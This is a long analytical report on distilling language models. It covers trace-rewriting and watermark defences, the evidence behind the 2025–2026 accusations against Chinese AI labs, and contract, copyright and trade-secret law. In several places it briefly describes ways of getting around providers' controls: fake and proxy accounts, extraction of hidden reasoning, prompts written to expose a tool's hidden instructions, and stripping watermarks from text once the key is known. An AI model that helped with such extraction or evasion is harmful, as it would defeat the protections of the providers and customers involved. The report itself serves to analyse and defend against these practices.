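Trace rewriting avoids the garbled text. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a second model rewrite each reasoning trace before releasing it. They told it to keep the answer and meaning while making the trace less useful for training. An optimising model proposed new versions of these instructions, and they kept the ones that most harmed the performance of proxy students. Students trained on the rewritten traces scored up to 61.3% lower than those trained on the originals, and the teacher's own accuracy rose by about 3% on one mathematics test and 22% on another.

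The teacher improved because the rewriter corrected its mistakes. The rewriter, GPT-OSS-120B, had about 17 times as many parameters as the 7-billion-parameter teacher. A company protecting its strongest model would have no better model to do the rewriting, so it probably wouldn't get the same gain. Ma and colleagues also tested only students trained by supervised fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether the damage would survive reinforcement learning.

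The same technique can plant a mark. Ma and colleagues had the rewriter insert a secret association between two arbitrary terms into 10% of the traces, then asked the student about the first term and looked for the second in its answers. They compared this with the green list and with an older method that replaces words with chosen synonyms. The figures below are percentages, and each test used 20 questions.

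| Mark | Teacher's accuracy | Marked Llama 3.1 8B detected | Unmarked Llama 3.1 8B flagged | Marked Qwen2.5 1.5B detected | Unmarked Qwen2.5 1.5B flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 88.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Green list | 71.2 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 0 |
| Secret association | 91.0 | 100 | 2 | 100 | 0 |

The teacher scored 88.8% without any mark. The synonym test flagged every marked student but also nearly every unmarked one, so it is useless. The green list failed completely on the Llama student here because 20 questions yield far too little text to reveal so weak a mark, although Sander and colleagues detected it in a similar student. The false-alarm figures for the secret association come from 100 random choices of questions put to each student. They show that the choice of questions rarely misleads the test, but are weaker evidence of how other models would respond.

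### What honest customers pay

A mark that changes a model's word choice can harm its writing in ways that standard benchmarks miss. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, re-examined an earlier scheme that trains a green-list mark into a Llama model's French. Accuracy on French benchmarks had fallen only from 64% to 61%. But when they asked the model to write stories in French, its perplexity rose from 4.63 to 28.27, and its average score from a language-model judge fell from 7.76 to 3.73. Halving the boost given to green-list words still left perplexity more than twice that of the unmarked model, and at a quarter of the original boost the mark was too weak to detect.

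One recommendation is to boost only the green tokens whose scores are already close to that of the model's first choice. This makes the mark sparser, but a provider investigating a suspect model can pool evidence from many answers, unlike someone checking a single essay.

Xu and colleagues reduce the harm in a similar way but don't remove it. At the setting that caught 55% of students, their 7-billion-parameter teacher answered 67% of the mathematics problems correctly. The same teacher, unmarked, scored 88.8% on a different set of school problems in Ma and colleagues' work, which gives a rough idea of the loss. A provider could spare most customers by marking only suspicious traffic, but researchers and companies that send thousands of similar questions for legitimate reasons look much like distillers and would get the worse answers.

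### How a planted mark compares with a habit of style

A planted mark is stronger evidence than a habit of style mainly because its false-alarm rate is easier to establish. A model that never saw the provider's text is no more likely to match one secret random list than another, so the tester can calculate the rate of chance matches. A watermark test can therefore reach a p-value of 10⁻⁵ without the shadow models that Chen and Du had to train. PROSE has less of this advantage because its templates are natural sentence structures, so its owner has to estimate the chance rate from unmarked models.

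The p-value is valid only if the provider fixed the key before examining the suspect. A provider that tried 100,000 keys would on average find one with a p-value of 10⁻⁵ or lower by chance. To show that it hadn't searched for a key this way, the provider could deposit the key with an independent body before releasing any marked text. Testing many suspects creates a similar problem. At a threshold of 0.01, testing 100 models that never trained on the marked text would produce one false alarm on average.

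A very small p-value also doesn't show how the marked text reached the student. It could have arrived through contamination, or even from another model, because students can learn to write marked text. The provider could narrow the possibilities by using a separate key for each group of suspicious accounts. A match with one group's key would then point to text sold to those accounts, though their owners might have passed it on.

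*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* points out that a provider has to start marking its outputs before a distiller collects them. Natural habits are already present in every answer a model has given, and anyone can check for them. Outsiders can verify a planted mark only if the provider shares the key, and a distiller who obtained the key could find the marked text and rewrite it before training.

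## The accusations of 2025 and 2026 and the evidence behind them

The best-known public accusations rest on evidence other than planted marks. In 2025, outsiders compared the wording of DeepSeek's models with that of American ones. In 2026, the American companies described what they had found in their own account records. The dispute over Kimi K3 involved both kinds of evidence, along with an accusation from the White House.

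### DeepSeek-R1 and the style of OpenAI's models

In March 2025, Copyleaks (2025), which sells software for detecting plagiarism and AI-written text, announced that 74.2% of the texts it had collected from DeepSeek-R1 matched the stylistic fingerprint of OpenAI's models. It said this indicated a "possible reliance" on OpenAI's model during R1's training.

Copyleaks used three classifiers that examined sentence structure, vocabulary and phrasing. It trained each one on text from the same four families, Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models, according to Digital Journal. A text was assigned to a family only if all three classifiers agreed. Tech.co's *Study* reports the company's figures, which show that the classifiers were right 99.88% of the time when they named a family, with a false-positive rate of 0.04%. When Copyleaks tested Microsoft's Phi-4, the classifiers failed to agree on 99.3%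 of its texts.

DeepSeek's 74.2% match rate is almost 2,000 times the false-positive rate, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the false-positive rate is per text and the accusation concerns a model. If a model's style happens to be close to OpenAI's for any reason, most of its texts will match, so a thousand matches are little more evidence than one. An investigator would need to know what share of models with no link to OpenAI have a style this close. Even if Copyleaks had tested ten unrelated models and none had matched, that share could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

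Requiring three classifiers to agree reduces errors less than it seems to. If each made a particular mistake 5% of the time, independently of the others, all three would make it together 0.0125% of the time. But these classifiers were trained on the same four model families, so they probably share many of their mistakes. None had a category for DeepSeek, so the result shows only that R1's prose was closer to OpenAI's than to that of the other three families.

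The comparison with Phi-4 also suggests that a match depends on something other than whether a model learned from OpenAI's outputs, such as how recent the outputs were or how much other training followed. Microsoft trained Phi-4 on a large amount of synthetic text and has described GPT-4 as its teacher. A reliable test should have found some of OpenAI's influence there, but this one found almost none.

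ChatGPT's text was also by far the most common chatbot text on the web when DeepSeek collected its data, so R1 could have picked up the style through contamination. The Copyleaks result and the evidence from o1's unusual characters are both compatible with distillation, but neither distinguishes it from the alternatives.

### The updated R1 and Gemini

DeepSeek released R1-0528, an updated version of R1, in late May 2025 without saying where its training data came from. Sam Paech, a Melbourne developer who builds tests of emotional intelligence for AI models, argued that the new model preferred words and expressions that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also favours. According to iAfrica, Paech thought DeepSeek had switched from synthetic data made with OpenAI's models to data made with Gemini. His published toolkit lists the words and phrases each model overuses and groups models with similar lists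 into a family tree.

Wiggers (2025) reported the claim in the TechCrunch article *DeepSeek may have used Google's Gemini to train its latest model*, but cautioned that it was not "a smoking gun". The developer of SpeechMap, a tool for testing AI models, separately thought the new model's reasoning traces read like Gemini's.

A family tree of this kind always places a model next to some other model, even if the true teacher is missing or there was no teacher. It doesn't show which model learned from the other. Rawat and colleagues found that overlapping vocabulary is weak evidence without an earlier version of the student for comparison.

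Paech's claim is stronger than most comparisons of wording, however, because he could compare the May R1 with the January version. If both shared the same pretraining, as successive releases of a model often do, text on the web cannot explain why only the later one sounded like Gemini. Something in the later training must have changed the style. That could have been Gemini's outputs, a bought dataset containing them, or a new reward that happened to favour similar phrasing.

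DeepSeek could easily have obtained the data, since Muennighoff and colleagues had collected Gemini's reasoning to train s1. To confirm the suspicion, someone would have had to measure how far other models' vocabularies moved towards Gemini's over the same months. Paech's evidence suggests that the change probably came from later training, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek ever queried Gemini.

### OpenAI's complaints about DeepSeek

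OpenAI made the first accusation in January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1. It told the *Financial Times* that it had linked DeepSeek to distillation of OpenAI's models, but it released no account data in support, so outsiders had to rely on its word.

OpenAI returned to the subject in a memo of February 12, 2026 to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. According to TechInformed, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on capabilities that OpenAI and other American laboratories had developed. According to Just Security, OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek's employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and used them to harvest outputs systematically.

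This charge is more specific than the one made in 2025 because it concerns what particular employees did. But OpenAI made it in a memo to legislators, and it had an interest in how Congress saw Chinese competitors. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* notes that the same memo discussed China's rapid construction of power plants and ChatGPT's growth. The charge may still be true, but OpenAI did not publish the records that would let anyone else judge it. Google made its own complaint the same month, describing a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini and blaming companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge.

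### Anthropic's report of February 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had together generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the companies had used proxy services, which resell access through networks of accounts and replace accounts that get banned.

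| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | Grounds for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions | Shared payment methods and synchronised timing; request metadata traced to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agent reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
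| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agent coding, tool use and coordination | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched the company's public product plans |

The three figures add up to about 16.6 million exchanges, or roughly 690 per account. One busy programmer with a coding assistant could produce that many, so the volume from any single account is weak evidence. Anthropic's argument depends on the accounts acting together. The company describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability.

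Coordinated accounts could belong to a reseller with many customers, or to one customer testing Claude or running a business on it, so the grounds for naming each company are more important than the totals. If the metadata is reliable, the trace to particular DeepSeek researchers and the match with senior Moonshot staff are good evidence. The reason given for MiniMax seems weaker, because infrastructure can be shared and many companies release products at similar times. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. A distiller would do this, but so would any heavy customer who wanted the best model.

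Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions and that, in some cases, industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available", but it only described the evidence and gave one approximate prompt, without releasing the records. Its account deserves more weight than OpenAI's of 2025 because it gives figures, methods and reasons specific enough for the accused companies to contest. Readers still have to trust Anthropic's reading of data that only Anthropic has.

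DeepSeek is the best known of the three companies, yet it accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges. Much of its alleged activity also leaves little trace in a student model's prose. Anthropic said DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against criteria so the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

### The larger figures for later in 2026

Anthropic next accused Alibaba, the maker of the Qwen models, first doing so in a letter seen by Reuters in June 2026. In it, Anthropic called the campaign the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic's models. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, dates the campaign from April 22 to June 5, and Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, puts the number of responses at 28 million.

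In September, Anthropic published new counts of exchanges for five companies. Its section on distillation gives no total, but the five figures add up to 189.9 million, and each is a minimum. News reports combined them into a single total, such as the "nearly 200 million" in Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Approximate average per day |
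|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The daily averages, which assume that "May to July" means all three months, show why the totals are a poor basis for comparing the companies. Moonshot's count is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. Anthropic observed DeepSeek for two weeks, so DeepSeek's count does not cover the rest of the year.

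The two figures for Alibaba are compatible. If the June letter counted everything up to June 5, no more than 28 million of the 151 million exchanges had taken place by then. The other 123 million would have taken place in the 56 days from June 6 to the end of July, an average of about 2.2 million a day. That is below the peak Anthropic reports, which is nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Either the campaign grew sharply around the time Anthropic made its accusation, or Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

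A count of exchanges also includes uses other than generating training examples. Most of the traffic Anthropic attributed to Zhipu was used to clean text that Zhipu had already collected. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some of their own customers' conversations to Claude, and that Alibaba also used Claude as an engineering assistant to help build its training infrastructure and research new model designs.

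In other ways the count is too low, because Anthropic named seven companies in September but gave figures for only five. Anthropic said the sixth, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and those conversations would have looked like ordinary customer traffic. The seventh, MiniMax, allegedly used a shell company to run a proxy service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers from this that the service exists to collect training data. That is a reasonable inference, but a reseller might also offer only American models because Chinese customers can easily get Chinese ones elsewhere.

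The proxy services also make attribution harder. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts it linked to Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second group of accounts, some of which had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic therefore cannot identify the company behind a request from a shared account or internet address alone. It would need something in the request itself, such as a name, a piece of internal code or a distinctive prompt. If it misattributed some shared traffic, the figures for individual companies could be wrong even if the total were right.

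### From collection to training

Account records normally cover only the collection of outputs, so they don't show how much of the text was kept after filtering, which model was trained on it, or how much that model improved.

Some of the September allegations go further because the accused companies seem to have used Claude to build the training systems themselves. Anthropic says SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and then launch and monitor the training runs. If so, Anthropic's records would include the code that did the training, which is much better evidence that SenseTime trained on Claude's outputs than the number of requests. Anthropic also says Alibaba converted Claude's reasoning into fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but doesn't explain how it knows this. Alibaba's engineers may have revealed it while using Claude to work on their own systems.

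Anthropic's wording about other companies is more cautious. Anthropic says that Zhipu "likely" used Claude's outputs throughout its training process, and that Xiaomi may have offered and then extended a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model to collect conversations it could run through Claude. The main evidence for Xiaomi's motive is that most of the traffic began just as the trial was ending. That timing is suggestive but has other possible explanations. For example, a company might examine a large batch of user conversations at the end of any trial.

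Proof that a company trained on Claude's outputs would not show how much the company gained from doing so. In February, Anthropic wrote that the rapid progress of the Chinese laboratories depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In September, it added that distillation had produced large gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It gave no figures for either statement. EconoTimes notes in *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* that the public disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributed to China's AI industry as a whole.

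The published experiments make a large gain plausible. DeepSeek greatly raised the scores of small models with 800,000 examples, and Alibaba's alleged collection was almost 190 times as large. But those small models started out weak and learned from a much stronger model. A company that already has a strong model and its own reinforcement learning has less to gain from each example, and nobody outside it can say how much less. To find out, its engineers would have to train the same model with and without the other model's text and compare the results.

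### Replies from China

Chen and Zhang (2026) responded to the Alibaba accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, told the newspaper that distillation was a common technique and that the allegations were an attempt to "kick away the ladder" from Chinese competitors. Less than three months later, Anthropic also accused SenseTime.

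China's Ministry of Commerce replied on September 9, the day after American security agencies accused six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique.

The ministry is right about the technique, and Anthropic had said much the same in February. That point does not answer the allegations about fake accounts, stolen payment cards and conversations that customers thought they were having with Kimi. The ministry's claim that the accusations lack a factual basis covers these too, but it is as hard to check as Anthropic's position while the records remain private.

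Critics also question whether Anthropic is in a position to complain. Fortune (2026) compared the February accusation with the copyright case that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion in September 2025, in which authors alleged that it had downloaded books in bulk from pirate libraries. The comparison is relevant to whether Anthropic's complaint is fair, but not to whether the account records are accurate.

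Customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek could help check one of Anthropic's allegations. If the two companies forwarded customers' conversations to Claude, those customers should have their own copies of the requests and replies. A company that used Kimi during the period could ask Anthropic whether its records contain the same text. Anthropic says the forwarded material included internal code and working passwords from large Chinese companies, an engineer's project at a state-owned enterprise, and data from a Russian government agency. These customers have good reason to stay silent, but others, including users in the United States and Europe, may not.

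### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable

The accusation that drew the most attention concerned Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Researchers were testing it by July 17. On July 22, Michael Kratsios, the White House's senior official for science and technology, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Moonshot denied it.

Fable had been on sale for only a short time when K3 appeared, so it is unlikely to account for much of K3's ability. Pretraining a large model takes months, and K3's would have been finished or nearly finished by the time Fable was released. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is much quicker. If Moonshot had collected Fable's outputs at the average rate Anthropic reported for Moonshot's use of Claude in general, about 250,000 exchanges a day, it would have had 800,000 examples in just over three days. DeepSeek trained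 its distilled models on that many. Moonshot could therefore have done some late fine-tuning on Fable's outputs, but it could not have built K3 from them.

Anthropic's own records suggest that the teacher was Opus rather than Fable. Its September report covers activity up to August, including the weeks before and after K3's release, and describes the campaigns as aimed at its Opus models. According to the report, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period, and the vast majority went to Opus. The report mentions only one attempt to copy Fable, by Zhipu, which wanted its computer security skills and gave up when Anthropic's safeguards got in the way.

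On the public evidence, the White House named the wrong Claude model, or at least one for which nobody has shown records. The dated product codes that Ryan Greenblatt got K3 to produce also included one for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, which fits Anthropic's account better than Kratsios's charge. Kratsios may have had information that Anthropic did not publish, and Anthropic says its report contains only examples.

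Researchers who spoke to TechCrunch doubted a larger claim, that distillation explained why K3 was so good. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the openly documented OLMo models, also doubted it. Researchers whom Shen quoted in the same month disputed that there was any evidence of distillation at all. The July critics were responding to the accusation before Anthropic published its figures for Moonshot's activity between May and July.

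The September figures weaken the view that there was no evidence, but they do little to reduce the doubt that distillation explains K3's strength. Moonshot's alleged 23 million exchanges are about 29 times as many as DeepSeek's training examples, so Moonshot would not have been short of data. But students trained on a teacher's text usually perform somewhat worse than the teacher, as DeepSeek's did. To do better, a developer needs a strong base model, reinforcement learning or both. A useful check would be to compare K3 with the Opus models Moonshot is said to have used, on tasks where the answers can be marked objectively. Distillation from Opus could hardly be the main reason for any results on which K3 beat Opus.

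Such a comparison would require running K3 on independent hardware. If Moonshot's service was sending some requests to Claude, a benchmark score measured through it could partly be Claude's. Nobody has shown that this affected any published score, and 300,000 requests in ten days may have been a small share of Moonshot's traffic. But anyone who measured K3 through Moonshot's API in July cannot rule out that their score was affected.

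The wording evidence adds little to this. Researchers who examined K3's wording found it consistent with exposure to a proprietary model's reasoning, but stressed that this was not proof. K3 also occasionally calls itself Claude, which is not proof either. The account records are stronger evidence, but they support a narrower claim than the White House made. If Anthropic's description is accurate, Moonshot collected the outputs of Opus models on a large scale in the months when it was finishing K3.

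### OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot

On September 30, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that a coordinated group had been extracting the reasoning its models normally hide from customers. OpenAI says the operators did not break its encryption or gain direct access to stored conversations, and that the earliest activity it saw was in the first week of July.

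Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that activity rose gradually until July 24 and 25, when OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern. By July 28, when OpenAI stopped the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but that it was unclear whether all of it was connected.

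On the two busiest days, the average user sent only four prompts. No single account would have looked unusual, so the case for a campaign depends on the similarity of the prompts. The accusation against Moonshot also depends on how OpenAI linked the core cluster to it. Johnson notes that OpenAI's post gives neither technical evidence nor reasoning for that link, and the company told him it was withholding further information for security reasons. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) places the accusation in the wider rivalry between the United States and China over AI.

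In its February report, Anthropic described the kind of metadata that had led it to each company. OpenAI gave no such description, so readers can't tell whether it traced the accounts to Moonshot's employees, a contractor, or a reseller that Moonshot also used. A shared reseller is a real possibility, since Anthropic found several companies using the same proxy services.

OpenAI called the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation", which it defines as the unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train or improve another. With that wording, OpenAI did not claim that anyone had trained a model on the material.

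The dates also limit what the accusation can explain about K3. Researchers were testing K3 a week before the activity peaked, so the prompts of July 24 and 25 cannot have contributed to the version they tested. Only the low-level activity of early July came before that version, and there was little time to use it. Greenblatt's observation in July that K3's hidden reasoning resembled that of OpenAI's models therefore needs another explanation, such as earlier collection that OpenAI has not described, a dataset from someone else, or training on another model that had learned from OpenAI's.

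Moonshot could have trained later models on the text, but only its own records could show whether it did. The known amount is small compared with the 23 million exchanges in Anthropic's report, though OpenAI has not published a total for the whole month. A small amount could still be useful, as the s1 experiment showed.

OpenAI said that other companies' models had the same weakness and that it had shared information about the incident with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Outside researchers reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August. Other providers may therefore have records of the same accounts, which they could use to confirm or dispute the link to Moonshot without publishing anything that would help future distillers.

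## What contracts, copyright and trade secret law allow

If Anthropic proved that a competitor had trained a model on Claude's answers, it would still have to show that this breached a contract or broke a law. It could rely on its contract with the customer, copyright, trade secret law or computer misuse law. Lawmakers wrote none of these laws with distillation in mind.

### What the terms forbid

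Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern the API, forbid customers to build any "competing product or service", so the ban covers more than competing models. Customers also may not resell Claude without approval, or help anyone else do what the clause forbids. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates this version to June 17, 2025, and Anthropic still displayed it in late November 2026. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users, took effect on January 1, 2026.

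The other entries in the table come from *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025), a study by a computer scientist at Princeton and a law professor at Stanford.

| Terms | Date | What they forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, commercial terms | June 2025 | Using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" |
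| OpenAI, terms for individuals | January 2026 | Using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" |
| Google, Gemini API terms | February 2025 | Using the services to develop models that compete with them |
| Meta, Llama 2 licence | July 2023 | Using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model |
| Stability AI, licence for the image model Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | July 2024 | Using outputs to create or improve any other foundational generative model |

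In July 2024, with the release of Llama 3.1, Meta dropped its ban on training other models on Llama's outputs. Developers who do this must put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name.

OpenAI allows its business customers some distillation. Its older *Business Terms* let them train classifiers for their own use and fine-tune models that OpenAI hosts. A 2025 copy of the agreement that followed keeps the ban on competing models but makes it subject to a "Permitted Exception".

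Under both companies' terms, the customer owns the model's answers as between the customer and the company, but the contract still forbids one use of them.

### Who has agreed to the terms

A contract binds only those who agreed to it. According to Henderson and Lemley, American courts enforce online terms if the user had to click to accept them, and usually refuse if the site only linked to the terms. A notice that signing in counts as acceptance falls in between. Anthropic requires users to accept its terms to create a Claude account, so it should have little trouble showing that an account holder agreed.

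Someone who opens an account under a false name also agrees to the terms, but Anthropic would have to show that this person was acting for the company it wants to sue. Account records therefore matter more on this point than anything the student model writes.

The terms don't bind someone who obtains the text without agreeing to them. A company that trained on ChatGPT conversations from public websites, as Gudibande and colleagues did, would have made no promise to OpenAI about them. The same is true of a company whose paid annotators put model-written text into its datasets without saying so, which Henderson and Lemley report sometimes happens.

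A vendor that collects answers to sell to a distiller is in a weaker legal position. Henderson and Lemley note that providers generally don't restrict the sharing of outputs, but Anthropic's business terms forbid supporting another party's attempt to train a competing model. If SenseTime bought transcripts of Claude conversations, as Anthropic alleges, Anthropic may have a contract claim against the vendors but none against SenseTime for that purchase. A proxy service that resells Claude without approval also breaches the terms, but its customers may have a contract only with the proxy.

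### Whether a court would enforce the promise

In the United States, state law governs contracts, federal law governs copyright, and federal law prevails where they conflict. Section 301(a) of the Copyright Act pre-empts (overrides) state-law rights equivalent to those of a copyright owner, such as the right to control copying. Most courts apply this rule even to material too unoriginal for copyright. Otherwise a company could use a contract to restrict copying of material that Congress left free for everyone to use.

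Courts disagree about whether a contract creates a right equivalent to copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a licence that barred commercial use of a database, reasoning that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only its parties. In 2022 another appeals court held that copyright law pre-empted a contract claim by Genius, a site where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius did not own the lyrics but accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms.

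A third case, *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), concerned a company that collected and sold public posts from the social network X. William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled that X was trying to create a private copyright system over posts it did not own. He also found that enforcing X's terms would stop people from relying on fair use, which permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent.

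Henderson and Lemley think distillation closely resembles the Genius case, since the provider does not own the answers and is trying to control what others make from them. They think bans on competition are the terms most likely to fail.

There is also a reasonable case that the ban is enforceable. Google displayed the lyrics and Bright Data sold the posts, but a distiller's customers never see the teacher's answers, so a court could treat the ban as a limit on how a customer uses a service rather than on copying. Bright Data's material was also open to the public, whereas Claude writes an answer only for someone who has signed up. And Alsup said he was not considering a negotiated contract between two sophisticated companies, so a signed agreement with a large customer might survive even where standard online terms did not.

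The law is unsettled in California, which matters because OpenAI's terms for individuals and Anthropic's terms for most business customers apply California law. Henderson and Lemley say only that the federal appeals court covering California "perhaps" rejects the *ProCD* approach.

The clause may be easier to enforce in Europe. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same ban, and Anthropic applies Irish law to its European business customers. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that when neither copyright nor the database right protects a database, EU database law does not stop a website owner from restricting its use by contract.

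In an American scraping case, LinkedIn enforced its user agreement against hiQ, which collected data from public profiles. LinkedIn had earlier failed to get permission to block hiQ, but in November 2022 the trial court found that hiQ had breached the agreement, partly through contractors who created fake profiles. hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction. The case did not concern AI training, but the fake profiles resemble the fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's reports.

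A defendant could also argue that the ban unlawfully restrains competition. Henderson and Lemley report that courts are more suspicious of a company that deals only with customers who promise not to compete than of one that simply refuses to deal. In 2024 a California court allowed a lawsuit to proceed on the claim that LinkedIn had given better access to companies that made such promises. Still, an antitrust claimant normally has to show market power, and a business that dislikes Anthropic's terms can choose from several strong models.

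### What a provider could recover

Even a provider that won might collect little. Henderson and Lemley expect damages to be hard to calculate, and Anthropic's business terms cap either side's damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits.

Suppose a distiller pays $2 million for Claude's answers and uses them to build a model that takes $100 million of Anthropic's sales. Anthropic could recover at most $2 million for breach of contract, because damages are capped at what the distiller paid. If the distiller paid with stolen cards, those payments may not count, and the cap could be zero.

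A fraud claim might avoid the limit, because California's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. That rule does not cover an ordinary breach of contract. OpenAI's terms are more favourable to the company, since those for individuals limit only OpenAI's liability, and its older business terms let it claim lost profits from customers who broke the restrictions.

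Both companies can ask a court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. An order to stop using Claude would add little, because Anthropic can close accounts itself. An order to withdraw a model trained on Claude's answers would matter far more, but a company in China could ignore it unless a Chinese court agreed to enforce it. For customers outside Europe, Anthropic's terms send damages claims to an arbitrator in San Francisco. An arbitrator's award of money might be easier to collect in China than an American court's judgment, because China has joined the New York Convention, the treaty under which countries enforce one another's arbitration awards.

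### Copyright in the answers

Copyright applies to everyone, including people who found the text in a public dataset, so it would solve many of these problems if it covered model outputs. But American copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office's 2023 guidance gives the example of a user who asks for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style. The machine determines the rhymes and the words, so the poem has no human author. The Office's January 2025 report on copyrightability kept this position, concluding that prompts alone do not currently give users enough control to be authors of the output, though people can own what they add or the way they select and arrange the material.

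In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court refused copyright for a picture whose owner had named a machine as its only author, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2026. Karim (2026) concludes in *Stealing the mind of a machine* that training on machine-generated outputs does not infringe copyright under traditional doctrine.

The distiller copies the source model's answers word for word into a training set, so Karim's further argument that distillation copies behaviour rather than text is not quite right. On this view, the copying is lawful because nobody owns the words.

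*Thaler* leaves open how much human involvement is enough, but settling that question would rarely help a provider. The distiller writes the prompts in a distillation campaign, so if elaborate prompts could earn copyright, it would go to the accused company. In 2023 a Beijing court recognised copyright in an AI-generated image, but gave it to the user who had written and adjusted the prompts. Anthropic and OpenAI also assign their customers any rights they have in the answers. Anthropic makes the assignment conditional on compliance with its terms, but the condition matters little if there is no right to assign.

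American law also prohibits breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, and a provider might try to use this law against people who trick a model into exposing its hidden reasoning. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this would work, because the lock has to protect a copyrighted work and a reasoning trace written by a model probably isn't one. In 2024 the Copyright Office said that bypassing a model's guardrails does not count as breaking such a lock.

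### Whether the answers can be secret

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An answer sold to a customer is a poor fit for this definition because the customer owns it and may normally publish it. Anthropic's terms even classify the answers as the customer's confidential information.

The law also allows reverse engineering, which means working out how a lawfully obtained product was made. Henderson and Lemley are unsure whether training a competing model on another's outputs counts as reverse engineering in the traditional sense. Even if it does, courts are split on whether a contract can forbid reverse engineering.

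A large collection of answers might qualify for protection even if no single answer does. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a rival used a program to gather millions of life-insurance quotes from a public website. A federal appeals court held that this could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single quote. Collecting quotes on that scale gave the rival something close to the database behind them.

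Anthropic could argue that the 151 million exchanges it attributes to Alibaba likewise reveal much of what makes Claude valuable. The comparison is imperfect because Compulife's quotes came from a fixed database that the rival was reassembling, while a model writes new text in response to the distiller's questions. A court would have to accept that a model's general ability is a secret that its answers reveal.

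The hidden reasoning trace is a better candidate for trade secret protection, because providers' restrictions on it are meant to keep it secret. Federal law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, so the use of false accounts would strengthen the claim. On these facts, OpenAI's September 2026 complaint about extracted reasoning fits trade secret law much better than a complaint about ordinary answers would.

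Such a lawsuit has a partial precedent. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, sued its rival Pathway Medical, alleging that Pathway had used a false medical identity to gain access and had then written prompts designed to expose the tool's hidden instructions. The dispute concerned the company's own instructions, which people may have written, rather than reasoning produced by a model.

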